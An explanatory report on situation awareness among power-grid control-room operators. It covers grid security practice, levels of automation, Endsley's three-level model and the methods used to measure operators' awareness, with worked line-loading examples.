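# Situation awareness in operators who supervise automation, and what it means for AI in control rooms

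## What do control room operators supervise, and how much of it is automated?

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a changing system, what it means for one's goals, and what is likely to happen next. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, apply the term to pilots, nuclear plant crews, anaesthetists and others who supervise a largely automated process. Most of the time these operators do little by hand. They are needed because the machine sometimes fails or a situation arises that nobody designed it for. By then they need to have noticed the relevant facts, understood them together and foreseen how they will develop. These are the three levels of situation awareness in the engineer Mica Endsley's model.

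The control room of a high-voltage electricity grid is a workplace of this kind. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), written by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes each of North America's four separate grids as essentially one large machine, in which customers consume electricity the instant that generators produce it. A transmission system operator is the organisation that keeps the high-voltage part of a grid within its limits. In this report, "operator" alone means a person at a desk.

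### A shift in the control room

A typical mid-sized control room in the United States has a shift supervisor, a lead operator and a second operator, who sit at banks of screens facing a wall-sized diagram of the network. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes their work in detail. American operators generally come to the job after working on line and substation crews or running reactors and power plants on navy vessels. The engineers who build the mathematical models of the grid often have advanced degrees and, according to the study, think about the grid quite differently from the operators.

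Operators mainly watch frequency, voltage and the loading of lines and transformers. Frequency is the rate at which the alternating current cycles, 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in North America. It falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Because frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, operators can tell from one number whether the whole grid is in balance. Voltage varies from place to place. Excessive voltage ruins transformer insulation, while low voltage can be the first sign of a collapse. Loading is the power a line or transformer carries as a share of its limit. An overloaded line heats up, sags and may short-circuit against a tree.

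Countries divide the work differently. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) runs the national network but owns none of the lines. NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* describes how its Electricity National Control Centre (ENCC) divides staff by time horizon. Forecasters estimate demand from weeks ahead down to the day before, a strategy team plans the period from 24 to four hours ahead, and an energy team handles the last four hours and the balancing. The energy team buys increases and decreases in output on a market that takes new prices every half hour. *Future of GB's Electricity National Control Centre*, written some years ago by Leslie, then head of national control, says the centre sent around 200 instructions an hour to between 300 and 400 generators.

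In North America, 180 transmission system operators answer to 18 reliability coordinators, control centres that each oversee a region and can give them binding orders. Operators do much of their coordination by telephone, with field crews, neighbouring control rooms and their coordinator, and whoever receives an instruction repeats it back before acting. Operators can switch lines, transformers and voltage-control equipment in and out of service from their desks. If a switch has no remote control, a crew drives out and operates it with a crank.

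### N-1 security

Suppose two parallel lines bring power to a city from a region with plenty of generation. Each line carries 60 MW (megawatts) and has a limit of 100 MW. Then lightning knocks one out. The city still needs 120 MW, so the remaining line has to carry all of it, a fifth more than its limit. If that line disconnects too, the city loses its supply. The grid was therefore insecure before the lightning, even though both lines were within their limits.

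Transmission system operators guard against this with a rule called N-1 security, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. *Towards Stochastic (N-1)-Secure Redispatch* (2025) gives a formal version for lines, under which the power flows must respect the limits both in the intact system and after the outage of any one branch. If two identical lines share a total transfer T, each carries T/2, and if one fails, the other carries all of T. The pair is therefore secure only while T is at most 100 MW, which means each line can carry only 50 MW, half its limit. In the example, the operator has to reduce the transfer by 20 MW before either line has failed.

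According to NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?*, NESO must hold backup power equal to the largest single source on the system, so that the country does not run short of electricity if that source is suddenly lost.

Experienced operators do the simple sums in their heads. In a training-simulator case that Anderson and colleagues describe, one of three lines between two substations is out of service and the other two run at about 70% of their limits. An operator would add 70 and 70 and expect that if either line tripped, the other would run at 140% of its limit. The computer calculates 134.8%, presumably because some of the power would flow along other routes. A real grid has many more routes. Power spreads over all of them according to the electrical properties of the lines, and losing one line changes the flow on many others, so the sums soon become too complex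 to do mentally.

### Congestion, redispatch and topological actions

A line or transformer is congested when it is loaded beyond its limit, or would be after one failure. The two lines to the city are congested at 60 MW each. Germany has this problem nationally because much of its wind power is in the north and much of its demand is in the west and south, while its electricity market sells power as though the lines between them had no limits.

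The standard remedy is redispatch, which means paying generators to change their output. In the example, a power station near the city produces 20 MW more and one at the far end produces 20 MW less. Total generation stays the same and the transfer falls from 120 MW to 100 MW. In 2024 transmission system operators in the European Union spent €4.3 billion on actions against congestion, according to *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management*, a report by ACER, the EU energy regulators' agency. The trade news service IWR Online (2026) put Germany's total congestion costs for 2025 at €3.071 billion, including €1.176 billion for redispatching conventional power plants.

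A topological action reroutes power by changing how lines connect inside substations. Lines end on busbars, which are heavy conductors that join them electrically. Many substations have two busbars with a switch between them called a coupler. While the coupler is closed, the two bars act as one junction. An operator can move some lines to one bar and the rest to the other, then open the coupler. This splits the junction in two, so power that used to pass straight through must take another route. Operators can also disconnect a line altogether, a cruder action that can draw power away from an overloaded neighbouring line.

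Such switching has little direct cost, and German law gives it priority over redispatch (Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke, 2026, *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems*). People still find many of the actions by hand. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) reports that planners at two European transmission system operators rely on experience, and have about 45 minutes for the task in Germany and under 30 in Belgium. Every split also takes the grid further from the fully connected arrangement that operators understand best, and leaves it less secure. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the size of the grid, so developers have turned to software. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that one decision-support tool, GridOptions, already helps control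 rooms plan for the following day.

In real time, US operators first try measures that are free, such as adjusting voltage equipment and generator voltage settings or switching lines. They then turn to measures that cost money, mainly redispatch. If those are not enough and the danger is serious, operators cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest (load shedding). When the grid exceeds a limit and this could set off a spreading blackout, they usually have 15 minutes to bring it back within the limit.

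### What already runs by itself

The fastest equipment works without human involvement. A protection relay measures current and voltage at a line or transformer and opens the circuit breakers when it detects a fault, typically within tens of milliseconds. Automatic reclosing then closes the breakers again, which often restores the line after a lightning strike because the fault has gone. Automatic generation control works over seconds. It compares the grid's frequency and its power exchange with neighbouring areas against their targets, and sends small corrections to selected generators.

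On a timescale of minutes, software analyses the grid and people respond. The analysis starts with state estimation, which computes the grid's state from thousands of readings that reach the control room every few seconds, some of them late, missing or wrong. The estimator combines the readings with a model of how the network connects and looks for the set of voltages that fits best. This is usually the set that minimises the sum of squared differences between measured and calculated values, weighted by each meter's accuracy. Suppose two lines feed a substation and their meters read 60 MW and 75 MW, but the customers there draw 120 MW. The readings cannot all be right. If the meter at the far end of the second line shows 60 MW, the 75 is probably the error.

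Contingency analysis applies the N-1 rule to the estimated state. The software removes one element, recalculates the flows and notes any limits they exceed, then repeats this for each element in turn. A single run for the western North American grid may cover more than 9,000 cases, some of which remove pairs of elements that could plausibly fail together. Standards there require an assessment every 30 minutes, but most utilities run one every five, which leaves time to repair the model if the calculation fails.

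Anderson and colleagues say users often neglect or do not completely understand the method's limits. The method compares one steady state with another and assumes that the grid gets from the first to the second without violent swings. It generally does not remove the equipment that would trip as a result, so it does not follow a cascade of failures. Any error in the estimate also affects the results. If the model shows a switch as closed when it is open, the thousands of results are calculated for the wrong grid configuration.

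Anderson and colleagues call this a small amount of automation and say that people perform most control actions. Marot, Kelly and colleagues, who work for grid companies and research institutes, stress how much has already been automated in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (2022): dispatching generation, reconnecting lines after faults, checking security, and increasingly controlling voltage. They write that operators in most control centres still do the planned switching, study the network before equipment goes out for maintenance, and step in after unplanned outages and in emergencies. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because machines do most of the measuring and calculating and take nearly all of the very fast actions, while people make most of the slower decisions.

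### Supervisory control and the degree of automation

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. The idea owes much to research on remotely operated robots. To study it, Brooks and Sheridan built a system, described in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, in which the person handled the unpredictable parts of a task and a computer-controlled manipulator did the well-defined parts under supervision. In automatic generation control, which is also supervisory control, operators set the schedule and the controller makes the corrections. If the controller breaks down, the operators go back to instructing power stations themselves.

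Supervision can be close or distant. To describe how distant it is, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At higher levels, the computer offers a set of options, then recommends one, then acts unless the person vetoes it. At the highest level, it acts entirely on its own. The scale mainly concerned the choice of an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, extended it to four kinds of work that a machine can take over, now known as the stages of automation, each with its own levels. They wanted a basis for deciding what to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

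| Stage | Grid example | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Alarms from substations | The screen lists every alarm as it arrives | Software groups related alarms and hides minor ones |
| Analysing it | Contingency analysis | The operator picks a failure and the software calculates the flows | Software tests every single failure and ranks the results |
| Selecting an action | Relieving an overloaded line | Software lists several switching actions | Software chooses one, and it goes ahead unless the operator objects |
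| Carrying it out | Changing a generator's output | Software sends a correction after the operator confirms it | Automatic generation control sends corrections every few seconds |

The level of automation at one stage does not determine the level at the next. In grid control rooms, the operator often makes a decision alone after a fully automatic analysis.

The degree of automation combines how many stages the machine covers with how fully it covers them. It can only be used to rank tools, and it cannot rank every pair. A tool that runs contingency analysis and recommends a redispatch has a higher degree of automation than one that only runs the same analysis. But the definition does not determine whether a tool that analyses everything and recommends nothing is more automated than one that analyses little but recommends an action.

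It also applies to one task at a time. A protection relay fully automates all four stages of a very narrow job, while the search for a topological action may involve no automation beyond the power-flow calculation that checks the result. Alarms are somewhere in between, because the machine delivers them but the operator has to work out what they mean. Kelly (2024) warns in *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3* that this is getting harder as the volume of data grows.

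However much of the work is automated, the operator's knowledge matters most when the automation fails, because the operator must then take over, perhaps with only minutes to act, starting from what they already know about the state of the grid.

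## What does an operator need to know, according to Endsley's model?

When Endsley developed her model, researchers used the term "situation awareness" freely but agreed on little about it. Some called it a skill, and one writer called it a sixth sense. She set out her theory in a chapter of *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), a conference volume edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce, and then in a journal article, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). Most research on decisions had dealt with static choices, such as which apartment to rent. Pilots and plant operators make many decisions in a short time, and each depends on an up-to-date picture of a changing system. Endsley wanted to explain how they form that picture.

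### The three levels

In her 1994 chapter, Endsley defines the three levels more formally. People perceive "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehend what they mean, and project their state in the near future. Elements are whatever matters for the job. For a pilot they include terrain and other aircraft, and for a grid operator they include flows, voltages and switch positions. Endsley thought it unrealistic to expect one list of elements to suit every profession.

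Suppose a line rated at 200 MW carries power to a city from a region full of solar farms. It is carrying 170 MW, or 85% of its rating, and the flow is rising. A parallel line is out for repair until the evening, and the cloud over the solar farms is clearing.

At the first level, perception, the operator knows each of these facts, which may come from three different screens, but has not yet connected them.

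At the second level, comprehension, the operator understands what the facts together mean for the goal of N-1 security. If this line tripped, the parallel line would normally take over its power, but today the power would have to move to longer routes. Suppose those routes have room for only 180 MW more. At 85% of its limit, the line carries 170 MW and appears to have a margin of 30 MW, but its load can rise by only 10 MW before a trip would overload the longer routes.

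The third level is projection. The operator expects the clearing sky to add 40 MW over the next 20 minutes, or 2 MW a minute, nearly all of it on this line. In about five minutes the flow will pass 180 MW and the grid will no longer be N-1 secure. In about 15 minutes the line will reach its own limit even if nothing fails.

An operator builds situation awareness over time, because a single reading of 170 MW does not show that the flow was 160 MW five minutes ago. Situation awareness also covers only what is relevant to the task, and the amount that is relevant grows and shrinks. If a neighbouring grid loses a large line, equipment that the operator could ignore a minute earlier starts to matter.

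### Why awareness is separate from decisions and performance

Endsley treats awareness, decision and action as separate steps. A person's awareness informs a decision, which leads to an action. The action changes the system, so the person has to assess it again. She uses the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an airliner in 1988, to show why the distinction matters. The crew believed the aircraft was hostile, so they followed their procedure, which required them to warn it and then fire. In her reading, the mistake was in their understanding of the situation, and the decision followed from it.

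An operator may also foresee the overload exactly and then open a coupler that overloads a different line. Another may notice nothing and still avoid an overload because the cloud comes back. In a 1994 chapter, Endsley mentions an experiment of hers in which better awareness went with better performance only among people who had the technical and operational ability to use it. Poor awareness did not always lead to poor performance either, because people who realised how little they knew could act more cautiously. She concludes that good awareness raises the probability of good performance but cannot guarantee it. Awareness is therefore hard to measure, since nobody can work out what an operator knew from the outcome alone.

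Endsley puts awareness at the centre despite this loose link, largely because of studies of experts. The psychologist Gary Klein found that fire commanders rarely compared options. Most of the time they worked out what kind of fire they were facing, and a suitable response came to mind as they did so. People who decide this way have little chance of choosing well if they misread the situation, because they don't compare alternatives.

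### Attention, working memory and mental models

People can pick up simple properties such as colour and movement across a whole scene at once. To identify most things, they have to direct attention to them, and attention is limited. Becoming more aware of one thing can therefore make them less aware of another. In one study that Endsley cites, pilots gave their attention to the things that contributed most to success in the task.

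The second limit is working memory, where people hold and manipulate the information they are using. Projection is particularly demanding because a person has to keep in mind the present state, the future state, the rules that lead from one to the other, and the actions that would suit the future state. In the line-loading case, a new operator would have to keep track of 170 MW, 180 MW, 2 MW a minute, the repair schedule and several possible remedies, and a single phone call could make them lose track.

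Experienced operators use long-term memory to get around these limits. They have built up schemata, which are stored patterns of typical situations; one might be "heavy solar export with one line out". Some schemata have a script attached, a ready sequence of actions for that kind of situation. Operators also have a mental model of the grid, a lasting understanding of how it works that changes slowly over years. From it they know, for instance, that power moves to other routes when a line trips. Endsley distinguishes the mental model from the situation model, which represents the grid's current state and may be out of date within a minute. She treats the situation model as the same thing as situation awareness.

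To describe how a mental model produces predictions, Endsley borrows from a theory of learning by Holland and colleagues. Let *s* be the state of the grid and *M(s)* the state it will actually reach a few minutes later. Nobody can hold all of *s* in mind, so the operator sorts it into a category, *P(s)*. The operator's model also contains a rule, *T′*, that predicts which category comes next. The model works when

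*T′(P(s)) = P(M(s))*

Predicting from the category should give the same answer as waiting to see what happens and then categorising it. When the two answers differ, the category may be too coarse or the prediction rule may be wrong. For example, an operator who has always treated "line at 85%" as one category may learn to split it according to whether the parallel line is available.

The categories also come with default values, which people assume unless they have information to the contrary. An expert can therefore recognise a situation that does not exactly match an earlier one, and can do so almost instantly. With enough practice, some of the work becomes automatic and needs very little attention. Endsley's example is the commuter who stops at red lights and brakes for other cars but can recall almost nothing of the drive home. However, people in this state respond less readily to anything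 new.

Endsley also counts operators' confidence in what they know as part of awareness. If three meters agree and a fourth contradicts them, the operator may believe the three but keep some doubt. Small changes in that doubt can greatly affect what the operator concludes.

### Goals and expectations

Endsley's model describes two ways of directing attention. In goal-driven processing, a person's current goal brings up a mental model, which determines what they look for. In data-driven processing, something in the environment catches their attention and may lead to a different goal. For example, an operator preparing to return the repaired line to service looks at switch positions and asks where the field crew is. Then an alarm shows the other line at 85%. The operator's goal changes to preventing an overload, so they turn to the solar forecast and to generators that could reduce their output.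 Endsley thinks people constantly alternate between the two kinds of processing. They need both to notice when their current goal is wrong without being so distracted by alarms that they can't finish a task.

In a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley distinguished local awareness, which serves one goal, from global awareness, which lets people judge which goal should come first. Her example was the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew entered the letter R into the flight computer to select a nearby beacon, but in the computer's database R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned off course. The pilots noticed more than a minute later and eventually turned back towards Cali, but they were still descending among mountains. Their display showed the sideways path clearly but did not show the height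 of the ground.

People recognise information faster when they expect it in a particular place, form or colour. They also interpret new information through the mental model they are already using, even when that information should make them drop the model. Endsley calls the result a representational error. Richard Pew, in the volume that Gilson and colleagues edited, describes a case from Detroit in 1987. An airliner took off without its flaps set after air traffic control had interrupted the crew's checklist. The crew had also received a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift. When the aircraft failed to climb properly, they attributed this to windshear and responded accordingly, and the aircraft crashed.

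The main clue that something is wrong is an event that the operator's mental model did not predict, or the absence of one that it did. The operator can then switch to another model, revise the current one, or keep it and change the plan. Endsley warns that people commonly keep revising a model they should abandon. For example, if the flow on the line rises faster than expected, the operator may blame a faulty meter, then a brief burst of sunshine, and only later consider that another line has tripped.

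### Stress, workload and the design of the system

Some of the factors Endsley lists belong to the person: ability, skills, training and experience. Others belong to the system and its surroundings: the system's capabilities, the interface, stress and fatigue, workload, complexity and automation.

Moderate stress can help, because people pay more attention to what is important. Under heavier stress, their attention narrows, they scan their displays less methodically, and they tend to decide before looking at all the available information. In 1972 the crew of an airliner over Florida became so absorbed in a problem with a landing-gear indicator that none of them noticed the aircraft was descending. About 100 people died. It is hard for people to notice that their own attention has narrowed, because however certain they feel that they are watching the most important reading, they cannot know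 this without checking the others. High workload has much the same effect, and Endsley treats it as one of the main sources of stress in dynamic systems.

A more complex system gives an operator more to understand as well as more to watch. Panteli and Kirschen write in *Situation awareness in power systems* that grids have become so large and complex that operators often struggle to form a complete and accurate picture of even their own part.

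The interface matters because operators see most of the system through it. In her talk, Endsley drew a chain in which the technical system picks up part of what is happening in the world, the interface displays part of that, and the person takes in part of what is displayed. The other two sources of information are direct observation and colleagues. A pilot can often look out of the window, but grid operators cannot see a line 200 km away, so if its meter fails they depend on calculated values or on someone they reach by telephone.

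Automation can reduce workload, but Endsley expected people to lose some awareness of information they no longer actively work with. There is a large literature on this problem.

### Errors at each level

Endsley sorts failures of awareness by the level at which they occur. The table applies her categories to the line-loading case.

| Level | Causes in Endsley's taxonomy | What the error could look like |
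|---|---|---|
| Perception | The information is missing or hard to detect, or the person does not look at it, misreads it or forgets it | The operator is on the telephone and does not see the flow pass 85%, or never heard that the parallel line is out |
| Comprehension | The person has no suitable mental model, uses the wrong one, or relies too much on default values | The operator sees 85%, assumes that the parallel line is available as usual, and concludes that there is plenty of room |
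| Projection | The mental model is too weak to predict with, or attention and memory run out | The operator knows that the margin is 10 MW but expects a rise of 0.5 MW a minute, and so counts on having 20 minutes instead of five |

All three operators leave the line alone. A louder alarm might help the first, but it would do little for the second, who has already seen the number and needs the display to connect it with the outage. The third needs a better solar forecast. The taxonomy is useful in practice because knowing only that an operator "lost awareness" isn't enough to choose between these remedies.

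Some errors do not belong to a single level. People who struggle to keep several goals in mind may overlook information about the goal they have neglected. Habit also causes such errors. A driver who means to stop at a shop on the way home may follow the usual route, pass the shop's sign and remember only on arriving home. An operator who has carried out the same switching sequence a hundred times could make the same kind of mistake when one step is different.

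The best-known count of errors by level comes from aviation. In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, Jones and Endsley (1996) classified incidents from reports that mentioned situational awareness, which crews and controllers had submitted to a voluntary NASA scheme. About 76% of the errors were failures of perception, 20% of comprehension and 3% of projection. Projection may be harder than the 3% suggests, because people can only report what they noticed afterwards, and a missed reading is easier to recall and describe than a poor forecast. Someone who misses a reading also never gets as far as making a forecast from it. The proportions could easily be different in a grid control room, where software monitors thousands of readings and raises the alarm itself.

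In a review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, Endsley found that situation awareness was a major causal factor in 88% of those involving human error. This figure shows how widely the concept applies, but it is weaker evidence about causes, because whoever classifies an accident afterwards already knows what the crew should have noticed.

### Awareness in a team

The operators in a control room each need to know different things. Endsley defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their responsibilities require, so the weakest member sets the limit for the team. If the lead operator knows that the parallel line is out, but the second operator, who is about to switch a neighbouring line, does not, the team's awareness falls short even though one member has the information.

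Where two people's needs overlap, they must have the same information and understand it the same way. This common understanding is usually called shared situation awareness, and much of a team's coordination consists of maintaining it through conversation or displays both can see. Team members do not each need to know everything, and an operator who tried to follow all of a colleague's work would have less attention left for their own.

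On a power grid, an operator's team includes people outside the control room. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, adopted Endsley's three levels in a voluntary guideline, *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017). The guideline opens with six questions that operators may ask. One is about the current status of the system, and the other five are about what people have done, are doing and will do, and how one operator's work affects another's.

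This fits 2007 research by the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which drew on transcripts from the North American blackout of August 2003 and interviews with experienced staff. PNNL found that operators need to know what their neighbours have decided and are doing, as well as the state of the neighbours' equipment. A breaker that shows as open on a screen may have tripped a moment ago, or a colleague may have opened it on purpose and be about to close it. In a later project, PNNL analysed what operators said to each other in a realistic simulator to assess their level of awareness at each point in the scenario.

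Other researchers describe teams differently. *Distributed situation awareness in command and control*, a study of three scenarios on a major British electricity distribution network, treats awareness as spread across all the people and equipment involved. Participants' awareness was different but complementary. Endsley's account also allows people to know different things, so the two differ mainly in where they look for a failure. Endsley would ask which person lacked something they needed, while the British study looked at how people and equipment held knowledge and passed it on.

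### What grid operators need to know

Endsley and others use goal-directed task analysis to find out which elements matter in a particular job. An analyst interviews experienced operators about their main goals, breaks these into subgoals, and asks which decisions each requires. For each decision, the analyst works out what the operator has to perceive, comprehend and project. Because the interviews start from goals, the requirements can include information that no current screen provides. Endsley had worked out such requirements for fighter aircraft and bombers before others applied the method to the grid.

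In the line-loading case, the operator's goal would be to keep the grid N-1 secure, with a subgoal of preventing overloads on the export lines. The operator must decide whether to reduce the flow, and by when. This requires them to perceive the flow, the rating, the status of the parallel line and the cloud cover. They must also comprehend how much margin would remain after losing the line, and project how long it will be until that margin is gone. A display that showed only the loading percentage would provide a small part of this information.

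After the 2003 blackout, researchers carried out a goal-directed task analysis of transmission operators' responsibilities. They used this work to establish a baseline for measuring operators' awareness and to suggest design principles for grid displays.

NERC has published a similar inventory by role. Industry committees wrote it from their members' experience, and many of the entries read more like duties than knowledge. The list for reliability coordinators has 19 entries, each marked with the levels it involves. Eleven involve all three, among them planning outages, watching the weather and coordinating with neighbouring regions, so more than half of the list includes anticipating what will happen next. The list also includes the status of the software itself. Operators need to know whether contingency analysis and the alarm system are working, because a quiet screen can mean either that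 the grid is fine or that the alarms have stopped working.

The markings also show how much the level a task requires depends on the operator's tools. NERC asks reliability coordinators to identify any actual or potential overload and marks this task as perception only. But the operator in the line-loading case needed comprehension and projection to see a potential overload coming. NERC's committees presumably had in mind an operator who reads the potential overload from a list produced by contingency analysis. That operator learns of the danger sooner and with less effort, but may know little about why the overload would occur or what would make it worse.

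## How is situation awareness measured, and does it explain anything?

An operator's actions do not show how much the operator understood, so researchers have to measure awareness separately. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) examined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and counted 38 tools for measuring it. The tools use questions about the situation, ratings by operators or observers, or physiological signals. There is little evidence about how well most of them measure awareness.

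### SAGAT

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, is the tool with the most evidence behind it. Researchers first work out what the operator needs to know, usually through a goal-directed task analysis, and write questions from the results. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, a good question is clear, is relevant to the operator's awareness and has a plainly right or wrong answer.

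The operator then works through a scenario in a simulator. The researchers freeze the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict and blank the screens. They ask what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, then resume the scenario. They compare the answers with the simulator's records, or with the answers of experts who had full knowledge of the situation, and score each level separately.

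Suppose researchers freeze a simulation of the line-loading case from the previous section when the flow is at 170 MW and rising by 2 MW a minute. The projection questions are about what will happen if nobody intervenes.

| Level | Question | Correct answer | Operator's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the flow on the export line, to within 5 MW? | 170 MW | 170 MW | 1 |
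| Perception | Is the parallel line in service? | No | No | 1 |
| Perception | Has the flow risen or fallen in the last five minutes? | Risen | Risen | 1 |
| Perception | Is the cloud over the solar farms thickening or clearing? | Clearing | Clearing | 1 |
| Comprehension | Is the grid N-1 secure now? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Comprehension | If the export line tripped, where would its power go? | To the longer routes | To the longer routes | 1 |
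| Comprehension | How far can the flow rise before such a trip would cause an overload? | 10 MW | 10 MW | 1 |
| Comprehension | Which of the longer routes would overload first? | The northern one | The southern one | 0 |
| Projection | What will the flow be in 10 minutes, to within 5 MW? | 190 MW | 175 MW | 0 |
| Projection | In how many minutes will the grid stop being N-1 secure? | 5 | 20 | 0 |
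| Projection | Will the line exceed its own rating within 20 minutes? | Yes | No | 0 |
| Projection | Will the parallel line be back within the hour? | No | No | 1 |

The operator scores four out of four for perception, three for comprehension and one for projection. The total is a respectable eight out of 12, even though this operator expects to have 20 minutes when there are only five. All three wrong forecasts come from one mistake, the belief that the flow is rising by 0.5 MW a minute, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated errors would be. A single lucky guess also raises a level's score by 25 percentage points. Researchers therefore need several freezes and several operators before they can conclude much.

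A wrong answer can also have different causes. Charles Billings discusses this in the opening commentary of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, a conference volume (edited by Garland and Endsley, 1995), using Richard Pew's distinction between ideal awareness, which matches the situation perfectly; attainable awareness, which a perfect observer could reach with the information available; and actual awareness. If the control room had no solar forecast, the operator could not have known that the rise would continue, and the remedy would be to provide a forecast. If the forecast was on a screen and the operator missed or misread it, the remedy would be a better display or more training.

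SAGAT requires freezing the task, which nobody can do on a real grid. Researchers also disagree about whether the freezes disturb the work. Some reviews found that they do, while another found no harm to performance or workload in any of the 11 studies that tested for it.

### SPAM

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed, the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. The researcher signals that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when they have time. The researcher then asks one question, such as whether the parallel line is in service, and records the answer and how long it took. An operator who already knows the answer responds at once, one who knows where to look takes slightly longer, and one who knows neither has to search. Operators therefore get credit in SPAM for knowing where to find something, which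 they do not in SAGAT.

Operators can put off a SPAM question until they are less busy, so the method tends to sample their easier moments. Its scores also correlate with workload, so a slow answer may come from a busy operator who knows the situation well. In six of the 15 studies that checked, the questions hurt performance or increased workload.

Endsley compared SAGAT and SPAM in a meta-analysis of 243 studies, published in 2021. One of her criteria was sensitivity, the share of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as between experts and novices. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. SPAM did so in 64% of studies. Endsley found the two methods equally good at predicting performance.

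The sensitivity figures probably overstate how sensitive both methods are. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, point out that a study could count as a success if at least one of its results was statistically significant, so a study that reported many results had many chances to succeed. The figures also count every missed difference as a failure of the method, although sometimes there may have been no difference to find because the theory was wrong. Even so, the gap between 85.5% and 64% is large, and Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as the current best practice. However, they found little evidence on whether its scores are consistent. One review looked for such evidence in five studies and found only low-quality evidence in two of them.

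### SACRI

The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI) adapts SAGAT to nuclear plants. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø described it in the volume that Garland and Endsley edited. Researchers freeze the simulator and ask about readings such as pressures and tank levels. The operator says whether each reading differs from its value a few minutes ago and from its normal value, and predicts how it will develop.

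Scoring uses signal detection theory, which separates the ability to notice changes from a habit of reporting them. If eight of 20 readings have changed, an operator who reports a change in six of those eight and in three of the 12 unchanged readings has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. An operator who reports a change in all 20 has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the answers show no ability to tell changed readings from unchanged ones.

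SACRI has been tested far less than SAGAT. It detected the predicted difference in three of the four relevant studies. The choice of measure can matter a great deal in this industry, where researchers still dispute the measure used in a simulator study of automation.

### Self-ratings and observers

The most popular self-rating scale is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which operators fill in after the scenario. The full version has ten items in three groups: demand on attention, supply of attention, and understanding. A short version has one rating from 1 to 7 for each group. The score is

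*understanding − (demand − supply)*

If an operator rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4, the score is 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. In a quieter scenario the same operator might rate demand at 3 and leave the other ratings unchanged. The score would then double to 6, even though the operator does not report understanding the situation any better.

In a separate meta-analysis from 2020, Endsley compared self-ratings with scores from SAGAT and SPAM. A few studies found moderate correlations between these scores and SART, a self-rating scale, but most found no significant correlation. SART did correlate with workload and people's confidence, and Endsley concluded that self-ratings reflect these more than awareness itself. People who have just done well may also rate their awareness higher than it was.

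Moens and colleagues describe a study that used QUASA, a tool in which people answer questions about the situation and rate their confidence in each answer. Higher SART self-ratings went with greater confidence but less accurate answers. Self-ratings can still help identify operators who are confident but wrong, and who therefore have little reason to check. Self-ratings are a poor way to compare two control room displays, because operators may prefer the display that makes them feel less busy.

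Workload should be measured separately from situation awareness, because a single score that combined the two could not show how they relate. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles during an inspection task. As workload rose, situation awareness fell by about 20%.

Observers can also rate awareness from what people do and say, and researchers in healthcare often use such ratings. But observers see only behaviour, and on several of these scales they agree less about awareness than about other skills.

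### Eye movements and physiology

Researchers are interested in eye trackers and other sensors because they could measure situation awareness during a real shift without asking operators questions. Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long. This is mainly a measure of perception, and an indirect one, because people can look at a reading without taking it in. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation with at least one eye-tracking measure. Pupil size and heart rate also change with workload and stress.

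In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025) tried to predict situation awareness by combining signals from six kinds of sensor worn by 31 volunteers. Two kinds recorded brain activity, and the others recorded eye movements, heart activity, breathing and skin conductance. The volunteers, most of whom had never flown an aircraft, monitored dials, radios, an autopilot and fuel tanks in a NASA simulation. The simulation froze 12 times in 24 minutes, and each time the volunteers answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness, such as whether a pump was on, whether a tank's level was rising, and whether it would pass its limit within 30 seconds.

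The researchers then tested how well the signals predicted the scores. Their measure of accuracy, Q², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score, and negative for worse ones. The basic models reached 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total. Models that first made a separate prediction from each sensor reached 0.41 for the total, and a version that used only brain waves and eye movements reached 0.48. When the researchers shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the signals, Q² fell below zero.

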